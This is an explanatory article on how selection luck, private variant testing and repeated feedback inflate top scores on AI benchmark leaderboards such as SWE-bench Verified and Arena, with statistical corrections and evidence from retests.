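They then work down the leaderboard in order of score, adding an entry to the leading tier if its range and those of all the entries already in the tier still share at least one position. On SWE-bench Verified, the ranges of the first 13 entries all include 6th place. Only two of the 14 benchmarks, Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench set, have a single entry in the leading tier.

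This rule can include entries that are unlikely to be the best. Those tied for 9th place have ranges from 5th to 21st, so few of their draws put them first. The leading tier also grows when the ranges include more of each entry's results, from 13 entries at 80% to 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. Draws of 268 tasks widen the ranges too, because they make the order less stable than a full set of 500 would. The tier gives a useful impression of how crowded the top is, but it isn't a formal test. The set of possible winners in *The Leaderboard Lottery* is one, and should include the truly best entry at least 95% of the time.

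### Does the adjustment remove the luck?

Xu and colleagues first checked their method on tasks that played no part in choosing the winner. They randomly split each benchmark in half 200 times. Each time, they used one half as a small leaderboard to pick a winner and calculate an adjustment, then scored that winner on the other half.

Before adjustment, the winner's score was too high on average on each of the 14 benchmarks, and the mean across benchmarks was 2.38 points. The adjustment reduced the average size of the error to 0.73 points. Halving the number of tasks multiplies the inflation by about $\sqrt{2}$, so 2.38 points on these half-size benchmarks corresponds to about 1.7 points on the full leaderboards.

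The adjustment was less accurate for individual benchmarks. It was too small on nine and too large on five. On LiveBench's instruction tasks, it left 3.22 of the original 7.83 points of error. On Tau2 Airline, it subtracted 5.94 points when the error was only 4.35. Each of these two benchmarks has only 50 tasks, divided into halves of 25, and all 200 splits reuse them, so much of the remaining error may be due to chance.

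Xu and colleagues checked the adjustment more directly in a simulation, where the true scores were known. They fitted a statistical model to the SWE-bench Verified results, giving each entry an ability and each task a difficulty that affected all entries, and used it to generate 100 artificial leaderboards with 173 entries each. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average. The adjustment reduced this error to 0.21 points, and an ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. These reductions, of 85% and 68%, are close to the 81% and 71% that the formula for tied entries gives.

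The simulation also suggests that the default adjustment for SWE-bench Verified is slightly low, because it subtracted an average of 1.20 points when 1.41 were needed. The real inflation is probably between 1 and 2 points, and 1.4 is a reasonable central guess.

Removing the average error still leaves a single score imprecise. In the simulation, the typical error in the winner's score (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction lowers every first-place score by roughly the same amount, although some winners were much luckier than others.

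### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that tasks are independent, but SWE-bench Verified draws all of its tasks from 12 software projects. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the mix of projects held nearly constant, and again with all the tasks from a project shifting together. The adjustment for first place hardly changed. It was 1.12 points in the original analysis, 1.20 in the first repeat and 1.16 in the second.

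The leading tier was less stable, with 12 entries in the first variation and four in the second. The second variation also used the smaller noise of a full-size benchmark, which may explain part of the drop. On Tau2 Telecom, grouping the tasks by type of problem raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points, but with only three groups this is a rough warning rather than a reliable estimate.

The released results cover one set of entries and runs. Resampling the tasks accounts for run-to-run noise that is independent across tasks, because each task's result already contains some. It can't account for a disturbance that affected a whole run, such as a slow server.

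The table also omits versions that developers tested but never published. If a developer tried 20 variants and entered the best, the published score includes luck from that private selection, which the adjustment doesn't remove. The adjustment also doesn't remove inflation from tuning prompts on the benchmark's own tasks, a problem that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses separately. The published adjustments are therefore more likely to understate than overstate the total inflation on crowded leaderboards, though the method may subtract too much from the score of a leader far ahead of its rivals.

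### An earlier estimate from prediction contests

Møllersen and Holsbø had already estimated the effect of luck on three contests run by Kaggle, a website where thousands of teams compete to build the most accurate prediction program. They had only the final scores, without results for each test item, so they used a simulation. They removed the highest observed scores, treated the rest as the true scores in a simulated contest, and adjusted the cutoff until the simulated winner scored, on average, as much as the real one.

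In a contest to predict obesity, the best of 3,498 teams scored 91.16% on 13,840 test items. Simulations that treated the observed scores as the teams' true scores produced a higher average winning score, 91.59%, so the observed scores were too spread out to be the true ones. Cutting off the assumed true scores at 90.62% reproduced the real winning score. By this estimate, luck added about half a point to the winning score, and 1,134 teams scored above the highest true score.

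A contest to identify cassava diseases had a clear winner, which scored 91.32% against the runner-up's 90.43%. The simulation gave no reason to lower the winning score, although 3,752 teams took part and the test set was about the same size.

The largest correction was for a contest to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. The contest scored teams by the chance that their program would rate a random melanoma image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The correction lowered the winner's score from 0.949 to 0.8975. Fewer than 2% of the 7,687 test images showed melanomas, so the score depended heavily on about 150 images at most. The correction is probably too large, because Møllersen and Holsbø treated the programs' errors as independent.

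They compare the top score with the best true score in the contest, while Xu and colleagues compare it with the winner's own true score. In both studies, inflation is small when the leader is well ahead and much larger when many rivals are close.

### What happens to records?

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, according to Xu and colleagues. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.90 points. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, notes that current practice is to check only whether the new average is higher, not whether the gap exceeds the noise.

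A 0.8-point rise in the record is weak evidence that the new entry is better than the old one, because the difference between two scores near 79% has a standard error of about 2 points when their noise has a correlation of 0.36. The increase may still be real. Luck also inflated the previous record, so correcting only the new score would bias the comparison against the new entry.

Together, the 13 records are much stronger evidence of progress. If all entries were equally good, the $n$th would have a $1/n$ chance of setting a record, because each of the first $n$ is equally likely to be the highest. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) uses this result as the baseline for a series without a trend. Over 173 entries, the expected number of records is

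$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{173} \approx 5.7,$$

including the first entry, which always sets one. Thirteen records in a single year is more than twice that, so luck alone is a poor explanation.

### When does luck change a trend?

The average frontier score equals the average true score of the record holder plus the inflation. Constant inflation raises a chart of frontier scores by the same amount everywhere, so the slope is wrong only while the inflation is changing.

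Steady progress keeps the inflation roughly constant. Suppose each new entry has a true score $c$ points higher than the last, starting from zero for simplicity, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise of entry $i$. After $n$ entries, the frontier score is

$$\max_{i \le n}\,(ci + \varepsilon_i) = cn + \max_{0 \le j < n}\,(\varepsilon_{n-j} - cj).$$

The first term on the right is the true score of the newest entry, which is the highest true score so far. The second is the average contribution of luck. An entry that is $j$ places older needs $cj$ points more luck than the newest to hold the record, so old entries become less and less likely to hold it. The average contribution of luck then stops growing, and the frontier rises by $c$ points per entry, the same rate as true ability. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) analyse how often records occur in this model in *Records and sequences of records from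 random variables with a linear trend*. Researchers have also used the model to describe record temperatures in a warming climate.

Without progress, $c$ is zero and old entries never drop out. The frontier then keeps rising slowly through luck alone. At a true score of 80% on 500 tasks, going from 100 to 1,000 equally capable entries with independent noise would add about 1.3 points.

Luck inflates the frontier more when progress slows. When each entry improves on the last by a tenth of a standard error, luck adds about 1.2 standard errors to the frontier. If the improvement falls to a hundredth, more entries remain in contention for the top score, and luck eventually adds about 2.1. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the frontier gains an extra 1.6 points during the transition, which partly hides the slowdown. When progress speeds up, luck adds less, which partly hides the speed-up.

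Inflation also makes progress look slightly smaller as a benchmark nears being solved, because the standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%. If inflation stays at about 0.6 standard errors, it falls from 1.1 points at a true score of 80% to 0.5 points at 97%. The measured increase is then 16.4 points, compared with a true increase of 17.

Even constant inflation makes models appear to reach a given score too early, by an amount equal to the inflation divided by the rate of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, or one point per month. At that pace, one point of inflation shifts the date by about a month. On SWE-bench Pro, frontier scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI, so 0.87 points of inflation shifts the date by less than four days.

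Selection luck is therefore a minor problem for long-term trends on these two benchmarks, and other faults matter more. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of the leaks into training data. If newer models have seen more of the benchmark than older ones, the leaks make the trend too steep, and the bootstrap can't correct that. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July because so many of its tasks were broken (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

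## What happens when a developer tests many versions and publishes one?

When a developer tests many variants in private and publishes only the highest scorer, that variant is probably better than the others, but luck probably raised its score too. Readers see the published score but not how many variants the developer tested.

The best-documented case is Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that a few large companies had tested many unreleased variants there. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena's operators rejected much of the criticism, and calculation can settle part of the dispute.

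### Counting the hidden variants

Arena shows unreleased models to visitors under code names. To find out who made them, Singh and colleagues ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. In each battle, the script asked both models who they were, then voted for a tie. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected the scores. If a model consistently named one company, the researchers counted it as that company's variant.

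The survey attributed 27 private variants on Arena's main board to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the board for models that read images, for a total of 43. The survey found none from academic laboratories, and 14 models remained unidentified.

The count of 27 Meta variants is approximate, partly because what a model says about its identity isn't always reliable. Some experimental systems from Arena's own team identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. Seven of the 27 variants, which shared the code name "unicorn-engine", gave only 18 identifying answers in total. The count may also be too low, because a small daily sample can miss variants that appear rarely.

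The figure of 27 is also a count of variants tested, not of scores discarded. Singh and colleagues did not have the private results, so they could not check how Meta chose the version it made public. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and the 27 variants may not all have been candidates for the same one.

The researchers see the rapid changes in first place as another sign of parallel testing. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a second Google model regained first place a day later. Developing a new model takes far longer than a week, so Google had probably been testing more than one at once.

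### What two live tests can show

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

The operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which uses Arena's name at the time. They complained that the paper had left out the margins of error: 27 points either way for the higher score, and 18 or 22 points, depending on the direction, for the lower one, which they put at 1054. If these are 95% margins, like those Arena prints on its board, the standard errors are about 13.8 and 10.2 points. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of

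$$\sqrt{13.8^2 + 10.2^2} \approx 17.2 \text{ points}.$$

Two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a third of the time. LMArena is right that such a gap is ordinary noise, but that doesn't answer the criticism. The copies were identical, so the whole gap was luck, and a developer that published only the better copy would have reported the luckier score. With these standard errors, the better of two identical copies scores 6.9 points too high on average.

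These margins correspond to roughly 600 and 1,200 votes, fewer than most models on the main board have. With 3,000 votes per copy, the average gain would be only 3.6 points.

The second test compared two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were strong candidates for release based on Cohere's internal tests, and each was slightly better on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If their standard errors were similar to those of the 8B copies, luck alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more about 3% of the time. So visitors probably did prefer one variant to the other, though some of the gap may still be luck.

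### The disputed simulation

The paper's best-known claim about the size of the gain comes from a simulation. Singh and colleagues drew the true scores of a set of variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and recorded the highest. They did this 100 times for each set size from 1 to 50 variants.

The reported result has changed. In the May 2025 revision of the paper, the appendix gives a gain of 50 points for 20 variants, but a sentence in the main text still gives about 100 points for ten. Press coverage, including The Decoder's, also gave the larger figure. The two figures can't both describe the same simulation. The highest of 20 draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of 27, while a gain of 100 points from ten variants would require one of 65. The appendix figure appears to be the corrected one.

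LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the spread determines the result. That is true of the simulation. The live test slightly supports the smaller value, because the two 32B variants were about 38 points apart, which is the typical gap between two draws from a distribution with a standard deviation of 27. But a single pair is very weak evidence of how much variants usually differ.

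*Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note from Arena's side, raises a more important objection: the simulation confuses real differences between variants with luck. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the simulation draws true scores and picks the highest without simulating any votes, so luck in the voting can't affect the result. All 50 points are therefore a real advantage of the chosen variant over the average one. The simulation shows how much a developer can gain by choosing well, but not how much a published score overstates the model's true score.

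LMArena ran its own simulation with identical variants, based on real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It added that this gain fades to zero as new votes arrive. It argued that any larger boost has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

### How much luck do identical variants bring?

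Singh and colleagues also cover identical variants in their appendix, and their result is close to Arena's. They multiply the standard error at 3,000 votes, 6.3 points, by the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which gives 17.7 points for 50 variants. The exact expected maximum is about 14 points.

Arena's figure of 11 points is somewhat lower than that. The highest of 50 scores varies by about 3 points from one set to the next, so the gap could be due to chance if Arena simulated only one set. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about identical variants. The table gives the exact expected gain, assuming independent normal noise.

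| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Such boosts matter at the top of the leaderboard, although LMArena calls them minimal. Thirteen points is nearly twice Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over the runner-up in November 2026.

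A developer can gain by submitting identical copies of a model, even if every copy stays public. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They assume that the developer cares only about coming first, either overall or in a category such as models with downloadable weights. Each copy collects its own random set of votes, which gives the developer another chance at first place. If the model is exactly as good as its only serious rival, submitting one copy gives the developer a 50% chance of coming first, and submitting two raises that to 67%.

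An extra copy also competes against the existing models, which can help or harm the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect on any model's chance of winning is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the number of votes for each pair of models. Copying helps when the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, and adds nothing when the model is certain to win or lose.

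### Separating a better model from a lucky one

Developers often end up with several candidates that differ in training data, settings or random seed, and Arena's visitors will like some of these more than others. When a developer publishes only the top scorer, its score includes both a real gain and luck.

Suppose the variants' true scores are normally distributed around their average with standard deviation $\tau$, and each observed score has independent normal noise with standard error $s$. The observed scores have a variance of $\tau^2+s^2$, so the highest of $N$ variants is expected to exceed the average by

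$$e_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2},$$

where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. For any variant with a given observed lead over the average, the expected real share of that lead is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, by the same formula that gives an entry's expected true score. The winner's lead therefore splits into

$$\underbrace{e_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}}_{\text{real gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{e_N\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}}_{\text{luck}}.$$

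Within a given test, the real part is proportional to $\tau^2$ and the lucky part to $s^2$.

Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of about 56 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each and a $\tau$ of 20 points. That figure leaves out noise and uses the shortcut. The exact expected lead of the chosen variant over the average variant is 47 points, of which 43 reflect better performance on Arena and 4 are luck that inflates its score.

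The balance depends on how much the variants differ. These are the figures for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected lead over the average variant | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.7 points | 0 points | 12.7 points |
| 5 points | 16.1 points | 6.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 10 points | 23.7 points | 16.9 points | 6.8 points |
| 20 points | 41.9 points | 38.1 points | 3.8 points |

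Luck adds less to the top score as the variants become more different, as it does for any group of entries, so the large gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* can't be mostly luck. Singh and colleagues write that when variants truly differ, the selection bias remains even with unlimited votes. The remaining gain is real, and it is a bias only if the published score is supposed to represent the developer's average variant. As votes accumulate, the published score becomes an accurate estimate of the published model's true score.

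For the two 32B variants, if $\tau$ were 20 points and the standard error were 12, about 28 of the 38 points would be real. The same calculation isn't possible for Llama 4 because nobody has published the spread among Meta's variants.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies a similar formula to 4,676 Arena matches and obtains gains of 32, 45 and 56 points for the best of 27 submissions. However, it measures variation between ways of running an evaluation, and the choice of AI judge contributes the largest share, so these numbers don't measure how much variants of one model differ when people vote.

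The split doesn't show whether the practice is fair. Singh and colleagues simulate a developer that tests several variants and publishes the best, while a rival submits only one. The first developer often ranks higher even though its variants are weaker on average. With 27 variants and a $\tau$ of 20 points, it could start 30 points behind on average and still publish a model that is truly 8 points better than the rival's average variant. The leaderboard would rank the two published models correctly but would be a poor guide to which company makes better models in general. The rival could fairly complain if it didn't know that it could test more variants too.

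LMArena replied that Cohere knew about the practice, or could have, because its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only when they questioned LMArena's operators in November 2024. The policy was evidently public, but few developers seem to have used it heavily.

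### A better Arena score is not always a better model

Even a real gain in Arena score may reflect what Arena's visitors like rather than general ability. Private testing also gives developers the prompts that visitors type, which they can use to tune their models to the site. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

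Singh and colleagues tested how much such data could help. They trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
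|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, fell slightly. A win rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so luck can't explain the improvement.

LMArena objected that this isn't an Arena result, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation is for models in general and may not hold for a model trained on similar prompts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve performance on Arena-style prompts without improving exam performance, but not how many Arena points the training would add. MMLU is also a narrow comparison, since a model can become more helpful in conversation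 without knowing more facts.

The Llama 4 launch provided a public example. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick but attributed it to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but it was not the model that people could download. According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised for human preference. When LMArena tested the standard version, it ranked 32nd.

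Luck is unlikely to account for most of that fall. The best of 27 identical variants gains about 13 points from luck at 3,000 votes. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model in early 2026 won 58% of votes against the 20th, a gap of 56 points. If scores were about as closely spaced a year earlier, a difference of 30 places was several times larger than the gain expected from luck.

Most of the experimental version's score probably reflected a real preference for its answers among visitors. Style seems to explain some of this preference, since the experimental version fell from second to fifth in Arena's alternative ranking, which adjusts for length and formatting. Fifth is still far above the released version's 32nd place, so either the adjustment missed much of what visitors liked or the two versions differed in other ways too. Whatever the reason, readers could easily credit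 the experimental version's score to the released version, and collecting more votes on the experimental version would not have corrected that mistake.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported in 2026.

### What Arena's current rules correct

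Arena has changed its policy since then. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps the main rules of the version dated 30 April 2026. Developers may still test several variants before a release, as capacity allows. Arena tells them the results privately and removes the variants from the site. A developer can withdraw an unreleased variant during testing, but once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score.

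If a released model has a score from anonymous testing, Arena now marks that score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had planned to use a similar mark only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep it until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The current rule sets no minimum number of variants and doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

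New votes remove luck because they played no part in the choice of variant. If Arena pools $n_0$ votes from testing with $n_1$ new ones, the expected luck falls to roughly

$$\text{original luck} \times \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}.$$

If a developer published the best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 test votes each, and those votes still counted, 2,000 new votes would reduce the lucky boost from 12.7 points to 7.6. Reducing it to 1.3 would take 27,000 new votes. In that case, LMArena's claim that the bias quickly goes to zero is too strong. If Arena calculated the score from the new votes alone, the boost from choosing a variant would disappear at once, though the score would be noisier at first. The policy doesn't specify whether the old votes count. Either way, the preliminary mark warns readers during the launch, when the score tends to get the most attention.

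The real gain from choosing a good variant and any advantage from tuning a model to Arena's visitors both remain, however many new votes are collected. Arena regards the gain from choosing a good variant as a benefit, and its policy still provides for sharing conversations with developers so that they can improve unreleased models.

The minimum of 1,000 votes limits the noise in each variant's score, but it doesn't correct for choosing the highest. Singh and colleagues assumed 3,000 votes in their calculation. With 1,000 votes each, choosing the highest score from the same number of identical variants would inflate it by 1.7 times as much. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* reports a median of 3,464 votes at launch, which gives a standard error of 5.9 points.

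Another rule addresses the problem behind the Maverick episode. A developer that wants a score on the board before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This prevents a score from passing to a different model, but it does not correct for luck, since the developer can still release a variant that scored well by chance.

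Allowing every developer to test several variants makes access more equal but doesn't reduce the bias. It may even increase the total inflation from luck across the leaderboard if more developers do so. The policy also doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tested, so a reader who sees a preliminary score can't tell whether to expect luck to have added 4 points or 14.

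## Do top entries fall back when they are tested on new tasks?

A top entry should score slightly lower on new tasks, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. On a typical benchmark, luck explains a fall of about one point. Scores fall much further in some retests and not at all in others, so luck can't be the only cause. Developers may have tuned the entry to the old test, the answers may have been in its model's training data, or the new tasks may be harder.

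### How to tell the causes apart

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a fall into three parts. Let $X$ be an observed score and $\mu$ the true score on tasks of that kind:

$$X_{\text{old}} - X_{\text{new}} = (X_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{old}}) + (\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}) + (\mu_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{new}}).$$

An entry's fall on a new test has three parts. The first combines selection luck, tuning and leaked answers. One entry's fall isn't enough to tell these three causes apart, but they affect different entries. The second part is the difference in difficulty between the two tests. The third is ordinary noise on the new test, which averages zero.

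| Cause of the fall | Entries that fall | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in selection | Mainly the winner | Pick the winner on a random half of the tasks and score it on the other half |
| Tuning through repeated feedback | Entries whose developers saw many scores | Compare the public score with a hidden set from the same pool, used once |
| Test items in the training data | Models trained after the tasks became public | Rewrite well-known tasks, with little-known tasks as a control |
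| Harder new tasks | All entries | Include models that could not have seen or tuned to the old test |

Splitting a benchmark's tasks at random keeps the two halves equally difficult on average, which is why Xu and colleagues used half-splits to check their adjustment. But a random split can't reveal leaks, because a model that saw the answers to one half in training probably saw the answers to the other half too. Evaluators can find leaks by testing on new tasks, but they then have to show that the new tasks are no harder than the old ones.

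### Why feedback is worse than a single choice

Suppose a developer prepares $k$ entries before seeing any scores, and the test has $n$ independent tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that at least one of the $k$ scores is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this limit to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

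$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 4,000 tasks and 1,000 entries, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 points of its true value. With 10,000 entries, this margin is only 4.0 points, because it grows as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ for $k$ entries and $n$ tasks.

This argument fails when earlier scores influence later entries, because the later entries then depend on the noise in the test itself. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits this on a test with yes/no answers:

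1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, about 500 lists remain after the second step, with an average score of 50.6%. The correct answer to any one question therefore gets about 253 of the 500 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 11. That small advantage is enough to make the majority answer correct on 61% of questions, while the best of the 1,000 random lists would score only about 52.6%. On questions outside the test, the majority answers are right half the time.

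The correct answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of lists, while the random scatter in the votes grows only as its square root. For $k$ well below $n$, the attack's score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} + 0.23\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

Going from 1,000 to 4,000 lists raises the score from 61% to about 71%, while the score of the best single list would rise by only 0.3 points. Rounding scores offers little protection. Kaggle rounded to the fifth decimal place, but Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works when the rounding step is as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 points here.

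Developers of language models rarely submit random answers, but one who keeps only the prompt changes that raise the score is doing something similar, though less efficiently. Hiding the tasks doesn't prevent this, because each reported score reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC Prize, an abstract visual puzzle contest. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting, meaning that entries fit the test's particular tasks instead of the general skill. With 100 times as many scores as tasks, the worst-case theory gives no guarantee against overfitting.

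### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce fewer scores. Their algorithm, the Ladder, handles each new submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden test.
2. If it beats the developer's best announced score by more than a margin $\eta$, announce the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, announce the old best score again.

A developer whose submission fails learns only that it didn't clear the margin. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the announced score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, which Blum and Hardt show is at most $2^B$, where $B = (1/\eta+2)\log_2(4k/\eta)$. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to every entry the developer could submit in any of these histories.

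The resulting error has two sources. Luck contributes roughly $\sqrt{B/n}$, which shrinks as the margin grows, and the margin itself contributes $\eta$. Balancing the two gives a total error of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The error now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, as it does without feedback. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even if the developer chooses all the entries in advance.

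The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 500 tasks and 100 submissions, the expression above comes to 28 points, leaving constants aside. It is also hard to choose in advance a fixed margin that suits a whole contest, so Blum and Hardt offer a practical version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best on the same tasks. For two entries near 79% on SWE-bench Verified, that is about 2 points. If the Ladder had been applied to the overall record in 2025, most of the year's new records would probably have gone unannounced, since the median increase was 0.8 points.

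A margin of one standard error is still lenient. A new entry exactly as good as the old one clears it about 16% of the time, so the announced score can still be partly luck. The Ladder also relies on developers not using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

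When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 honest submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality using the practical version of the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed. They suggest that overfitting is often mild in practice partly because developers who use a test only to check whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best are effectively following the Ladder already.

### Older evidence from contests and image recognition

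Kaggle contests test this idea well. During a contest, teams see their scores on only part of the test data, and the rest decides the final ranking. If Kaggle splits the data at random, both parts are equally hard on average, and neither reveals its answers. A fall from the public score to the final one then reflects selection luck or tuning to the public scores.

The best-known example of a top entry falling back comes from a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in particle-collision data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) reports that the team finished seventh, and that it had reached the top with a script that resubmitted slightly altered versions five times a day, the most Kaggle allowed, until one scored well by chance. The winner, Gabor Melis,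 was clearly ahead of everyone else on the hidden data.

Such cases seem to be exceptions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, though Møllersen and Holsbø point out that several of its analyses do indicate some. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows contests with large gaps between public and hidden scores, but it picked them for those gaps, so they don't show how common large gaps are.

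Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than noise on sets of this size could explain.

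The order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped from first to third. This put it level with a model that had originally ranked fourth with 82.5%. Later and better models lost less than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points, while an older one, VGG, lost 8.1. If tuning had caused the falls, the later models should have lost more, because their developers had more past results to learn from.

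Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected. The better models lost fewer points, but a model that starts with few errors can lose fewer points even if its errors grow by a larger factor. The best CIFAR-10 model made 2.8 times as many errors on the new images, and VGG made 2.2 times as many. The stable order of the models is stronger evidence that tuning had not distorted the ranking much, though it can't rule out tuning that helped all models about equally.

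These studies predate today's language models, which are trained on huge amounts of web text that can include the test. Image classifiers had no comparable way to memorise the answers.

### Language models on new problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), an early test of leaks, compared models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with their scores on 1,205 new problems of similar difficulty. People wrote the new problems without help from language models. The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

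Harder problems give a different result. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn each existing problem into a small program that generates new versions. The program changes the numbers, names and wording, keeps the solution method, and calculates the correct answer. To pass the automatic checks, it must also reproduce the original problem's known answer. Experts then solved all 220 new competition-level problems themselves and accepted every one.

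Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four sets of problems:

| Problem set | Difficulty | Circulation | Change on new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy | Very wide | +0.35 points |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard | Limited | Almost none |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | Wide, but more recent | About half the AIME 2024 fall |
| AIME 2024 | Hard | Wide | −14.2 points |

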